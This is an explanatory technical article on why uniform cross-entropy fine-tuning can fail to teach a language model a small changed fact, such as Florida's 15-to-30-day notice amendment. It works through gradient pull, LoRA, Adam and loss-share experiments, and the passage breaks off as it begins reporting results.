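# Why fine-tuning can miss a small factual change in a mostly unchanged text

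## What does the training loss see when only a few words of a text have changed?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on new text. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general model to a field such as law or medicine, and often to teach it facts missing from its original training data. In many of these texts, only a few words carry the new fact, and the rest is boilerplate or wording unchanged from the previous version. A model trained on such a text may learn to predict nearly all of it and still miss the number it was meant to learn.

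Texts of this kind are common wherever outside rules fix the wording. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) give the examples of citation formats, drug labels and clinical forms, where the fact is a short span inside a long required text. Amended laws are similar, as are answers in which someone has corrected one figure and left the rest unchanged.

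### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "jumps" into "jump" and "s". Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explain this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is".

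Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer versions of Meta's Llama have a single token for every number of up to three digits. The number 10 is therefore two tokens on Qwen and one on Llama 3. It is three on the French company Mistral's model, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), because that tokenizer adds a token for the space in front.

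Training consists of predicting the next token over and over. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe how the training program scores each prediction: it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct next token and computes minus its logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.1 costs 2.30 and 0.01 costs 4.61. This is the cross-entropy loss for one token. For a whole text the program takes the average:

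$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the correct token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the correct tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of trained tokens.

Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response and uses the prompt as context. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) shows the usual way to do this. Its code labels every prompt token with −100, a value that common software libraries skip when they compute the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore distinguishes the prompt from the response, but it does not distinguish a fact from the wording around it.

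The loss also depends on which earlier tokens are used as $y_{<t}$. In training, the model predicts token 40 from the correct tokens 1 to 39, even if it would have written different ones. This is teacher forcing, which *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) calls the "implicit standard" for today's models. In use, there is no correct text to supply, so the model continues from its own earlier output. This is free generation, and the mismatch between the two settings is called exposure bias.

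Teacher forcing matters for facts that take several tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, give the example of the current US president. Once "Donald" or "Joe" is in the text, a pretrained model can be expected to predict the surname from its pretraining, so most of the difficulty is in predicting the first token.

Gradient descent turns the loss into learning. The gradient gives, for each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

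$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch of text and does the same again. One full pass through the training texts is an epoch.

### Fine-tuning, in full and with LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning applies this same procedure to chosen texts, often pairs of a prompt and the desired response. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls it "no different from pre-training", apart from a much smaller and better dataset. In pretraining, a fact may appear in many documents with different wording around it, while a fine-tuning set may contain it in only one paragraph or a few near-copies of that paragraph. The loss is computed the same way in both cases.

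Updating all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many people use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and add a product of two small matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than both $d$ and $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 128 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. Heimann and Jacob use that rank in their main experiments, which run for three epochs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama 3.1-8B.

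LoRA changes which parameters are trained, but Hu and colleagues use the same sum over tokens as the loss for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed the capacity of the added matrices. However, its supervised experiments measured log loss, which is an average over tokens, so two methods can have the same loss and still differ on a fact that makes up a fiftieth of the text.

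### A statute paragraph with two new tokens

The Florida Legislature's *Committee Substitute for House Bill No. 1417* (2023) amended the rule for ending a month-to-month tenancy. A landlord or tenant previously had to give "not less than 15 days' notice" before the end of a monthly period, and the new text requires 30. Every other word in that subsection stayed the same.

Take a rounded version of this as the running example. A statute paragraph is 100 tokens long, and the model trains on all of them after a short prompt that names the law. The tokenizer works digit by digit, as Qwen's does, so "15" was the tokens "1" and "5", and "30" is "3" and "0". Two tokens differ from the original. They are the fact tokens. The other 98 are the surrounding tokens, and because they are identical in the old and the new version they are also unchanged tokens. (On Llama 3 the same amendment would alter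 a single token.)

Changed facts can make up a small share of the training tokens in realistic text. Heimann and Jacob built the NC-Real training set by altering values in real eviction statutes, and those values account for 3,128 of its 139,252 trained tokens, or 2.2%.

For the running example the loss formula becomes

$$L = -\frac{1}{100}\Big[\log p(\text{"3"} \mid \cdot) + \log p(\text{"0"} \mid \cdot) + \sum_{\text{98 others}} \log p(y_t \mid \cdot)\Big]$$

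where the dot stands for the prompt and all the correct tokens before the one in question. Every logarithm has the same factor in front, 1/100. Suppose the model's probability for "3" rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss falls by 0.016. Suppose instead that its probability for "monthly" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, somewhere in a clause that nobody amended. The loss again falls by 0.016. Nothing in the formula records that "3" is the point of the exercise, or that the paragraph ever had an earlier version. The old text does not appear in it at all.

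A more general formula makes the missing term visible. *PriFT* (2026) describes a family of methods that multiply each token's loss by a weight $m_t$, which must not be negative:

$$L_m = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Setting every $m_t$ to 1 gives the standard loss. Fine-tuning with these equal weights is called uniform fine-tuning. It gives the two digits 2% of the total weight, a fraction we call their loss share.

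Two changed digits in a text of 100 tokens have a loss share of 2%, but they can supply much more than 2% of the loss. Suppose the model has learned the old law well and gives each of the 98 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.98, while "3" gets 0.05 and "0" gets 0.6 when it follows "3". The unchanged tokens then add up to a loss of 1.98 and the two digits to 3.51, so the digits supply nearly two thirds of the total. Their share of the gradient can be different again, so a small loss share is a reason to suspect that the change will be missed, but does not show that it will be.

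### Three cases that look alike

People speak of teaching a model a new fact in situations that differ in what the model would have said beforehand.

One case is a value swapped inside an existing text, as in the Florida amendment. If the model learned the old law, it already favours the old number where the new one belongs, and training has to overturn that preference. Research on knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts in a model and leave the rest alone, deals with the same situation in shorter texts, often a single statement such as "The president of United States is" followed by the new president's name. Liu and colleagues note that even methods which update only selected weights maximise the probability of all the statement's tokens indiscriminately.

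Heimann and Jacob measured how strong the old preference can be. On their OpenFDA set, made of drug labels with invented doses, the untrained Qwen model favoured the true dose by an average of 2.04 units of log-probability per token, which makes each token roughly eight times as probable. For Llama the gap was 3.35, or about 28 times. The new values in NC-Real are deliberately odd, such as thirty-seven days or 7.25 percent, so that the model could not have learned them from a real statute. This also makes the experiment somewhat unlike ordinary lawmaking, because a legislature that moves from 15 days to 30 picks a number that the model has probably seen in many similar sentences.

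If the model never knew a fact, there may be no old version of the text, so the tokens around the fact, such as a citation and some template wording, can't be called "unchanged". The model also has no strong preference for a wrong answer. Heimann and Jacob approximate this case with Housing-QA, a set of yes-or-no questions about the housing law of particular US states. They kept 1,176 items where Qwen gave neither answer a probability of 0.7 or more. This filter is looser than "never knew", because a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.65 still leans towards an answer, and it may be right on about half of such items.

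The edited text can also be the model's own answer. For example, the model writes a paragraph that says 15 days, a person changes it to 30, and the corrected paragraph becomes training text. The model produced the error, but it also produced the unchanged tokens, so it probably predicts those well already. The closest test in Heimann and Jacob's study is RealVal, which teaches true values that the model has been shown to get wrong. For Qwen, they scored 1,138 values from real statutes against six alternatives of the same type and found 368 that the model failed to rank first. They then repeated the comparison with six new alternatives to remove chance failures, which left 246 values. Because the surrounding text in RealVal comes from the legislature, it tests the correction of a wrong belief but not training on the model's own lightly edited prose. Its results may carry over to that situation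 only in part.

### Three ways to fail

"The model did not learn the fact" is just as ambiguous.

The model may learn the fact slowly. In the running example, the probability of "3" rises with each epoch but is still below that of "1" when training stops. Liu and colleagues observed a milder, related effect when they updated a model repeatedly on a single statement: the tokens it predicted badly at the start improved only gradually, while those it already predicted well became disproportionately probable. More training would fix slow learning, but it would take longer and might damage other knowledge.

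The model may also never learn the fact. In that case, the probability of "3" levels off below that of "1", and more epochs under the same settings do not help. A single score at the end of a three-epoch run cannot distinguish this from slow learning. Telling them apart requires tracking the probability of the fact tokens through a longer run. The average loss over all 100 tokens would be a poor guide.

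The remaining possibility is that the model has learned the fact but can use it only when the correct preceding text is supplied. Such a model rates "30" above "15" when given the statute word for word up to the number, but does not produce "30" when it writes the text itself. Heimann and Jacob found a large gap of this kind on NC-Real. After uniform fine-tuning, Qwen gave the new value a higher probability than the original on 90.9% of the test items (the overwrite rate). When the same model generated a continuation by always choosing the most probable next token, the new value appeared within the first sixty characters in 4.7% of cases, the old value in 9.5%, and neither in 85.9%.

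Both tests started from the same statute text, so errors before the value cannot explain that gap. The ranking test supplies each candidate value token by token and compares the new value with only one alternative. In free generation, the first token of the new value must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

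## When do the unchanged words outweigh the new fact in the gradient?

The two new digits in the Florida paragraph have a loss share of 2% regardless of what the model has already learned. Their share of the gradient depends on how badly the model predicts them, how badly it predicts the other 98 tokens, and whether a weight change that improves the prediction of one token improves or worsens the predictions of the others.

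### The pull of a single token

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

With this formula, the loss for a correct token $y$ becomes

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to each logit. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 at the correct token and nothing elsewhere. The logarithm of the sum contributes $p_v$ at every token. Together:

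$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

The last symbol is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, so the gradient is the model's probabilities minus this "one-hot" target. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) derived this formula for text generators in general, and *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the model gives the new digit "3" a probability of 0.01 and the old digit "1" a probability of 0.95. Gradient descent then pushes the logit of "3" up with a strength of 0.99 and the logit of "1" down with a strength of 0.95, and spreads the remaining 0.04 of downward push over the rest of the vocabulary. For an unchanged word that the model predicts with a probability of 0.98, the upward push is only 0.02. In general, the upward push on the correct token's logit, which we call the token's pull, is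 $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

When the model gives a fact a very low probability, lowering that probability further raises the loss but hardly changes the pull. If the probability of "3" is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, its loss doubles from 4.61 to 9.21, but its pull rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

The pull also fixes the length of the whole logit gradient to within a factor of about 1.4. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved bounds of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $e_y$ for the one-hot target, the bounds at the logits are

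$$\sqrt{\tfrac{V}{V-1}}\,(1-p) \;\le\; \lVert p - e_y \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

On the left, $p$ inside the double bars is the full list of probabilities; elsewhere it is the correct token's probability. The gradient is shortest when the probability on wrong tokens is spread evenly over the vocabulary and longest when a single wrong token holds all of it. An amended digit's gradient is near the maximum length because the old digit holds most of the remaining probability. The gradient for a sentence's first word is closer to the minimum because hundreds of words could fit there. At equal $p$, the amended digit's gradient can be up to 41% longer than the first word's.

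Their Proposition 4.2 carries the bounds back through the network to the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

$$\Big(\prod_{j>\ell} c_j\Big)\,|w|\,\sqrt{\tfrac{V}{V-1}}\,(1-p) \;\le\; \lVert \delta_\ell \rVert \;\le\; \Big(\prod_{j>\ell} d_j\Big)\,|w|\,\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

Here $\delta_\ell$ is the gradient at layer $\ell$, and $c_j$ and $d_j$ are the smallest and largest factors by which layer $j$ can stretch a small change. Reinforcement learning gives the token a weight $w$, which depends mostly on how good the answer was. The rest of the proof doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or on where the token came from, so setting $w = 1$ gives the result for cross-entropy. The sign flips because Yang and colleagues maximise a reward while fine-tuning minimises a loss, but the gradient's length is the same. For the weighted loss with token weights $m_t$, $w$ becomes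 $m_t/N$.

These bounds are loose. If each layer's largest stretch exceeds its smallest by only 10%, the two products differ by a factor of 21 after 32 layers. The lower bound is also less reliable than the upper one, because some logit gradients can cancel almost completely on the way back to the activations, whatever the value of $p$. This can happen in Llama 3.1-8B because only 4,096 activations determine about 128,000 logits. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for the gradient with respect to the weights, $\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell\rVert \ge \gamma(1-p)$, assuming that the weights can move every logit independently. That assumption fails when a LoRA run leaves the output matrix frozen.

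The theory guarantees that a well-predicted token has a small gradient, while a badly predicted token usually has a large one. This is consistent with measurements by Yang and colleagues, who sorted tokens by probability while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and found that the gradient over all the model's weights was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

### Two digits against 98 other tokens

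Now give both new digits a probability of 0.01, so that each has a pull of 0.99 and a loss of 4.61. Together they have a pull of 1.98 and a loss of 9.21. What they are up against depends on how well the model predicts the 98 unchanged tokens:

| Probability of each unchanged token | Summed pull of the 98 | Fact's share of the summed pull | Fact's share of the loss value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.4 | 6% | 21% |
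| 0.9 | 9.8 | 17% | 47% |
| 0.98 | 1.96 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.098 | 95% | 99% |

Whether the unchanged words outweigh the new fact depends on how well the model already predicts them, not just on how many there are. If the model has nearly memorized the old statute, the 98 unchanged tokens contribute about as much to the gradient as the two changed digits (1.96 against 1.98). If it gives each unchanged token a probability of only 0.7, they contribute about fifteen times as much as the digits.

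The fact always makes up a larger share of the loss than of the pull, because a token's loss keeps growing as the token becomes less likely, while its pull levels off. In a batch where the new digits account for 82% of the loss but only half of the pull, someone who looks only at the loss could easily overestimate how much training is concentrating on them.

The same calculation works for a real training set, Heimann and Jacob's altered statutes (NC-Real), which has about 43.5 surrounding tokens for every value token. If the model gives the new values almost no probability, the two groups have equal summed pulls when the average surrounding token has a pull of 0.023, or a probability of about 0.98. A base model reading an unfamiliar statute is unlikely to predict the surrounding tokens that well, so by this calculation their summed pull starts out much larger than that of the value tokens.

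In real text, some unchanged tokens can also be much harder to predict than others, such as an unusual section number, a choice between "shall" and "must", or the start of a new clause. Suppose 90 of the 98 unchanged tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other eight have 0.1. The 90 easy tokens then have a summed pull of 0.09, while the eight hard ones have 7.2, more than three times that of the new digits. Almost all the competition with the new fact therefore comes from those eight tokens.

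### Gradients that point in different directions

The tokens don't all push the weights in the same direction, so their pulls can't simply be added. Each token's gradient is a vector with one entry per weight. If these vectors are at right angles to one another, their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. Taking length as proportional to pull, $n$ tokens with a pull of $1-p$ each give a total length of $\sqrt{n}\,(1-p)$ instead of $n(1-p)$.

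For the two digits this gives $\sqrt{2} \times 0.99 = 1.40$. The 98 unchanged tokens give 0.20 if each has probability 0.98, as in a well-known statute, and 2.97 if each has probability 0.7, as in a less familiar one. The digits' gradient is seven times as long as that of the unchanged tokens for the well-known statute, and about half as long for the less familiar one. When the pulls were summed, these ratios were one and one fifteenth. The break-even probability of an unchanged token falls from 0.98 to 0.86.

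Length still does not say what happens to the fact. For a small step of gradient descent, the change in the loss of a fact token $f$ is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_f \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\lVert g_f\rVert^2 + \sum_{t \ne f} g_f \cdot g_t\Big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$ and the dot product $g_f \cdot g_t$ measures how far two gradients agree. If the other gradients are all at right angles to $g_f$, every dot product is zero. The other tokens then have no direct effect on the fact, however long their gradients are. If the dot products are positive, the surrounding text helps to teach the fact. If they are negative and large enough, the fact gets worse while the average loss improves.

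Training on the unchanged tokens may well help the model learn the new digits. A weight change that makes the model recognise this particular statute could raise the probability of all its tokens, including the new digits. But training on the unchanged tokens may also hurt, for example by strengthening the model's memory of the old version, which contains the old digits. There is little direct evidence from edited texts on which effect is stronger.

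There is evidence from pretraining that token gradients mostly cancel. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and computed for each weight

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \nabla \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\nabla \ell_i\right|}$$

which is 0 if all tokens push the weight the same way and approaches 1 if their pushes cancel. The average of $D$ over the weights was high from the start of training and rose towards its maximum at the point where the loss began to fall much more slowly. They measured the same kind of cancellation in the loss changes of single tokens. As it rose from 0.5 to 0.95, it cut overall improvement tenfold, while the shrinking size of those changes cut it by only 1.5 times.

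Mircea and colleagues interpret this as systematic opposition between tokens, in which improvement on some comes at the expense of others. But a high $D$ in the gradients is weaker evidence of opposition than it looks. If the pulls on a weight are independent and normally distributed around zero, $D$ is about $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 unrelated tokens give a $D$ of about 0.9. The result does make it implausible that the pulls simply add up, at least for varied text. The square-root calculation is probably a better guide there, although gradients from the tokens of a single statute may align more than those from a random batch of web pages.

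Yang and colleagues observed interference more directly, again in reinforcement learning. When they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they trained on those high-probability tokens alone. In a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that should have become more probable did so. Large gradients from surprising tokens can therefore push other tokens' probabilities in the wrong direction. The new digits in an amended statute are themselves surprising tokens, so they can cause this interference as well as be affected by it.

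### Do noisy tokens or easy tokens crowd out the fact?

Researchers who reweight tokens have given conflicting explanations of why uniform fine-tuning neglects facts. The calculation with $1-p$ helps to sort them out.

In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to tokens that nobody could predict. They fine-tuned models on streams of news and Wikipedia text, then tested them with questions about the contents. Even with a well-tuned learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning brought a "nearly negligible" improvement. In their example, a slightly outdated model is trained on the statement that the UK prime minister is Rishi Sunak, followed by a sentence beginning "Reports suggest". Sunak was a prominent politician before he took office, so the model may already give "Rishi" a fairly high probability. "Reports" always gets a low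 probability because a new sentence can begin in so many ways. The uninformative word therefore has the larger loss and the larger gradient.

If "Rishi" has a probability of 0.3 and "Reports" has 0.001, their losses are 1.20 and 6.91, a ratio of nearly six, but their pulls are 0.70 and 0.999, a ratio of 1.4. No pull exceeds 1, so a single noisy token cannot overwhelm a fact's pull, but a news article contains many noisy tokens. Articles in one of the three streams averaged about 510 tokens. New articles also bring new noise, so the noisy tokens' part of the gradient does not disappear as the model learns.

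Hu, Mitchell and colleagues' explanation is a hypothesis, supported mainly by the better results of a method that learns which tokens to upweight. Uniform fine-tuning may also have done poorly because the models were trained on documents but tested with questions, so they may have learned some facts in a form that the questions did not bring out. The example also fits an amended law less well than a new prime minister. If the model knows the old number, it gives the new one a very low probability, so the new number's pull is nearly the maximum.

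An opposite explanation comes from Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, a position paper. They argue that common, easy tokens use up the gradient and leave little for the rare, hard ones, which they call gradient starvation. Their equation 3 states it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\rVert \,\big|\, y_t \in \text{easy}\big] \gg \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\rVert \,\big|\, y_t \in \text{hard}\big]$$

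This claim compares the average gradient of one easy token with that of one hard token, and it is backwards for tokens the model already predicts well. An easy token with a probability of 0.98 has a pull of 0.02, while a hard token with a probability of 0.01 has a pull of 0.99, which is 49.5 times as large. The upper bound above, the more secure of the two, rules out a large gradient for a token whose probability is close to 1 unless the layers amplify it enormously.

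The argument works if it compares totals, since fifty easy tokens together outweigh one hard token when their gradients point in the same direction. It is also more plausible early in training if "easy" means quick to learn instead of already learned. A model that has never seen a citation format may predict it badly at first, and the format's tokens provide most of the gradient while the model learns them. As their probability rises, their gradient shrinks, so the new fact's share grows unless training stops first.

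The mistake affects the remedy that Shen and colleagues propose. They want to choose weights that make the weighted gradients of easy and hard tokens about equal, which they expect to lower the weight of easy tokens. For the two tokens above, their formula would instead give the easy token 49.5 times the weight of the hard one.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from earlier research on classifiers, where it has a more specific meaning. Suppose an image classifier can recognise a cow either by its shape or by the grass around it. Once it uses the grass to classify the image correctly, the loss for that image falls to nearly zero, leaving little gradient for learning the shape. Fine-tuning on text is different because each token has its own loss, so predicting "monthly" correctly does nothing to reduce the loss on "30".

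ProFit starts from the same $1-p$ formula but concludes that training should ignore the improbable tokens. Liu, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens of reference answers as essential or trivial, and computed their probabilities with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The essential tokens were mostly probable, while most of the improbable tokens were trivial. In those answers, a large gradient therefore usually comes from replaceable wording. In an amended statute, it may come from the amendment itself, and a method that ignores improbable tokens would then fail to teach the model the change.

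These accounts all concern the same quantity but apply to different texts. When a fact replaces a well-known value in a well-known text, noisy and easy tokens need not be a serious problem at the start of fine-tuning, because the new fact contributes more to the gradient than any other token. The noisy-token account applies to texts with a lot of free wording. The repaired version of the starvation account applies to long required formats that the model has not yet learned.

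*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes the competition in terms of signal and noise. The paper is about unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. It assumes that only a few tokens have gradients that point in the useful direction on average, and that the rest add only random noise. If 2 tokens out of 100 are useful and every token adds the same amount of noise, training on just those 2 instead of all 100 improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven. For fine-tuning, it is a strong assumption that the other tokens add only noise, because the gradients from unchanged wording often have an average direction of their own, such as towards the style of a legal code.

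### Tokens that the model wrote itself

For text that the model wrote itself, the idea that the other tokens add only noise is more than an assumption. Suppose the model draws the next token at random from its own probabilities and training then uses that token as the correct answer. Averaged over the possible draws, the gradient at the logits is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\,p - e_y\,] = p - p = 0$$

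Token $v$ occurs with probability $p_v$, so the one-hot targets average to $p$ and the gradient at the logits averages to zero. The gradient for the weights is a fixed linear function of the gradient at the logits, so it also averages to zero.

A single sampled token still produces a gradient. Its average squared length at the logits is $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, which is about 0.04 for a token whose most probable option has probability 0.98. If the gradients of 98 such tokens are unrelated, their sum has a typical length of about 2. The gradients of the two new digits also have a combined length of about 2 if the old digits hold nearly all the remaining probability. So in one paragraph, the noise from the 98 tokens is about as strong as the gradient of the fact. Over four paragraphs that contain the same change in freshly sampled wording, the noise only doubles, while the gradient of the fact can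 grow up to fourfold.

If the text is by another author, who chooses the next token with probabilities $q$, the average gradient is $p - q$, and it stays the same from one document to the next as long as the difference in style does. A legislature's phrasing or a competitor's house style therefore gives the model something consistent to learn besides the fact. This is a reason to expect the model to learn a corrected number more easily when a person changes only that number in the model's own answer than when they rewrite the whole answer.

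The result requires the same prompt and the same model, and it holds exactly only before the first update. Many systems sample more conservatively than the model's raw probabilities, and some always take the most probable token. Either way, $q$ is sharper than $p$, and training makes the model more confident in its usual wording. The edit also breaks the condition for every token after it, because the model wrote those tokens after "15" and training presents them after "30". Repeating the same sample for several epochs also departs from these conditions, since the model can then memorise the choices it happened to make in that sample.

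### What the Adam optimizer changes

With plain gradient descent, the factor $1/N$ in the loss weakens the fact further. At the same learning rate, adding 98 tokens to a two-token text divides the step from each digit by 50. But most people train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately.

As *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes, Adam keeps a moving average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a moving average $v$ of its square. Apart from a correction in the first steps, the update is

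$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

with a very small constant $\varepsilon$. Dividing the loss by 100 divides both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 100, and the ratio stays the same. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, describe their method as "invariant to diagonal rescaling of the gradients". In practice the cancellation is not perfect, because $\varepsilon$ does not shrink along with the gradient and $N$ may vary between batches. Still, the length of the text as such has little effect on the size of the step.

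Adam rescales the gradient for each model weight, but it doesn't change the proportion each token contributes to that gradient. Suppose the new digits contribute +1 to the gradient for some weight and the other tokens contribute −3. The sum is −2, so Adam moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the other tokens and raises it on the digits. Rescaling the sum doesn't change its sign, but counting the digits four times in the loss makes the sum +1, and the weight moves the other way.

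Adam does help a rare kind of token if that token has weights of its own. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each class of data has a separate weight $w_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the loss. Under gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, the remaining distance to the solution after $t$ steps is

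$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t \, w_k^{(0)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a single step removes 98% of the distance for a class with a share of 0.98, while half the distance remains after 34 steps for a class with a share of 0.02. A larger step size doesn't solve this, because the frequent class would soon overshoot. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the direction of each gradient, so $\pi_k$ has no effect and both classes advance at the same speed.

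Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They also modified a data set of handwritten digits so that half of the images belonged to about 10,000 classes with five examples each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. The difference disappeared when they made all training samples nearly orthogonal, so that gradient descent learned each one independently. Imbalance therefore slows learning only when the gradients of different samples interact.

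A changed fact only partly resembles their rare classes. "3" and "0" are common tokens with well-trained output weights, but their use in this place in this statute is rare, and the model has to store that use in weights it also uses for the surrounding words. With LoRA, all the tokens share the same small matrices. Adam's equalising effect is therefore likely to be weaker for the Florida amendment than for a rare word.

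With Adam, noise from other tokens can slow the learning of a fact even when that noise averages zero. If the fact contributes a steady gradient of 1 to a weight, and the other tokens add random gradients with a mean of zero and a typical size of 7, the average $m$ settles near 1 and $\sqrt{v}$ near 7.1. Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, so the weight moves at about a seventh of the speed it would have without the noise.

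### How slow learning turns into none

The unchanged tokens may outweigh the fact only at the start of training. Their pull falls as the model learns them, while the fact's pull stays near its maximum as long as the model gives the new value a low probability. From the top of the table of pulls to the bottom, the fact's share rises from 6% to 95% as the model improves on everything else. If training were unlimited and the model could fit every token, any positive weights, including uniform ones, would lead it to predict every token correctly.

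Progress on the fact is hard to see for a long time, though. If the digits "3" and "1" are the only two candidates and "3" starts at a probability of 0.01, the difference between their logits has to change by 4.6 for "3" to reach 0.5. If gradient descent updates that difference directly with a constant step size, the probability of "3" is only about 0.13 halfway through the time required. Nearly all of the model's answers at that point still give the old law.

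Most fine-tuning runs are short, so a new fact may get too few steps to be learned. Heimann and Jacob present each of the 229 altered facts in NC-Real under four different headings, so the model sees every new value twelve times over three epochs. In the toy problem of Kunstner and colleagues, twelve gradient steps at a loss share of 2% leave 78% of the distance still to cover. Adam and a well-chosen learning rate should do much better, but running out of steps is the most straightforward way for slow learning to fail.

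Learning-rate schedules further limit the training available for the new fact. Many runs lower the learning rate towards zero, so the steps are smallest at the end, when the fact has its largest share of the gradient. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last third of the steps accounts for only a ninth of the learning rate summed over the run.

Early stopping can end the run at the wrong moment. A common rule is to stop when the average loss on held-out text no longer falls. In the running example, doubling the probability of both new digits from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the average loss by 0.014. If the probability of the 98 unchanged tokens slips from 0.98 to 0.97 at the same time, that adds 0.010 and offsets most of the gain. The rule works even less well if the held-out texts contain different facts from the training texts, because the loss then doesn't measure whether the model has learned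 the new digits. On computer code, Heimann and Jacob found that an average of this kind was nearly the same for two training methods, although the methods differed by 19.2% when every class of token counted equally.

Gradient clipping guards against occasional huge updates. If a batch's gradient is longer than a set limit, clipping shrinks the whole gradient to that limit. This keeps the proportions between tokens but reduces the fact's step when noise from the surrounding tokens pushes the gradient over the limit. In the running example, with unrelated gradients and unchanged tokens at 0.7, the total length is 3.28, so a limit of 1 (in the same units) reduces the digits' contribution from 1.40 to 0.43. With unchanged tokens at 0.98, the digits' contribution would be 0.99 after clipping. Adam does not undo this reduction, because the shrinking factor differs from batch to batch and Adam's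 moving averages span many batches.

None of these settings makes a fact unlearnable, because the same uniform loss could still teach it with more steps, a later stop or a gentler schedule. Learning plateaus permanently only if something in training keeps opposing the new fact or the model lacks the capacity to learn it. The simplest case is a training set that still contains the old law. Suppose it has two copies of the old paragraph for each copy of the new one, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the old "1" a probability of two thirds and the new "3" one third, and further epochs will not change those probabilities.

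## How much does the new fact's share of the loss matter in experiments?

Gradient arithmetic shows that the words around a changed number can outweigh it, but not how often this happens in a real training run. In the most direct test so far, Heimann and Jacob trained the same models on the same texts and changed only how much each token counts in the loss.

They compared uniform fine-tuning with group-balanced fine-tuning, which sorts tokens into groups, such as answers and citations, and gives each group a fixed share of the loss regardless of how many tokens it has. One version gives every group an equal share. The other gives an equal share to every unbroken run of tokens from the same group, so a sixteen-token citation counts as much as a one-token answer. The two versions usually scored about the same, and where they differ, the results below give a range.

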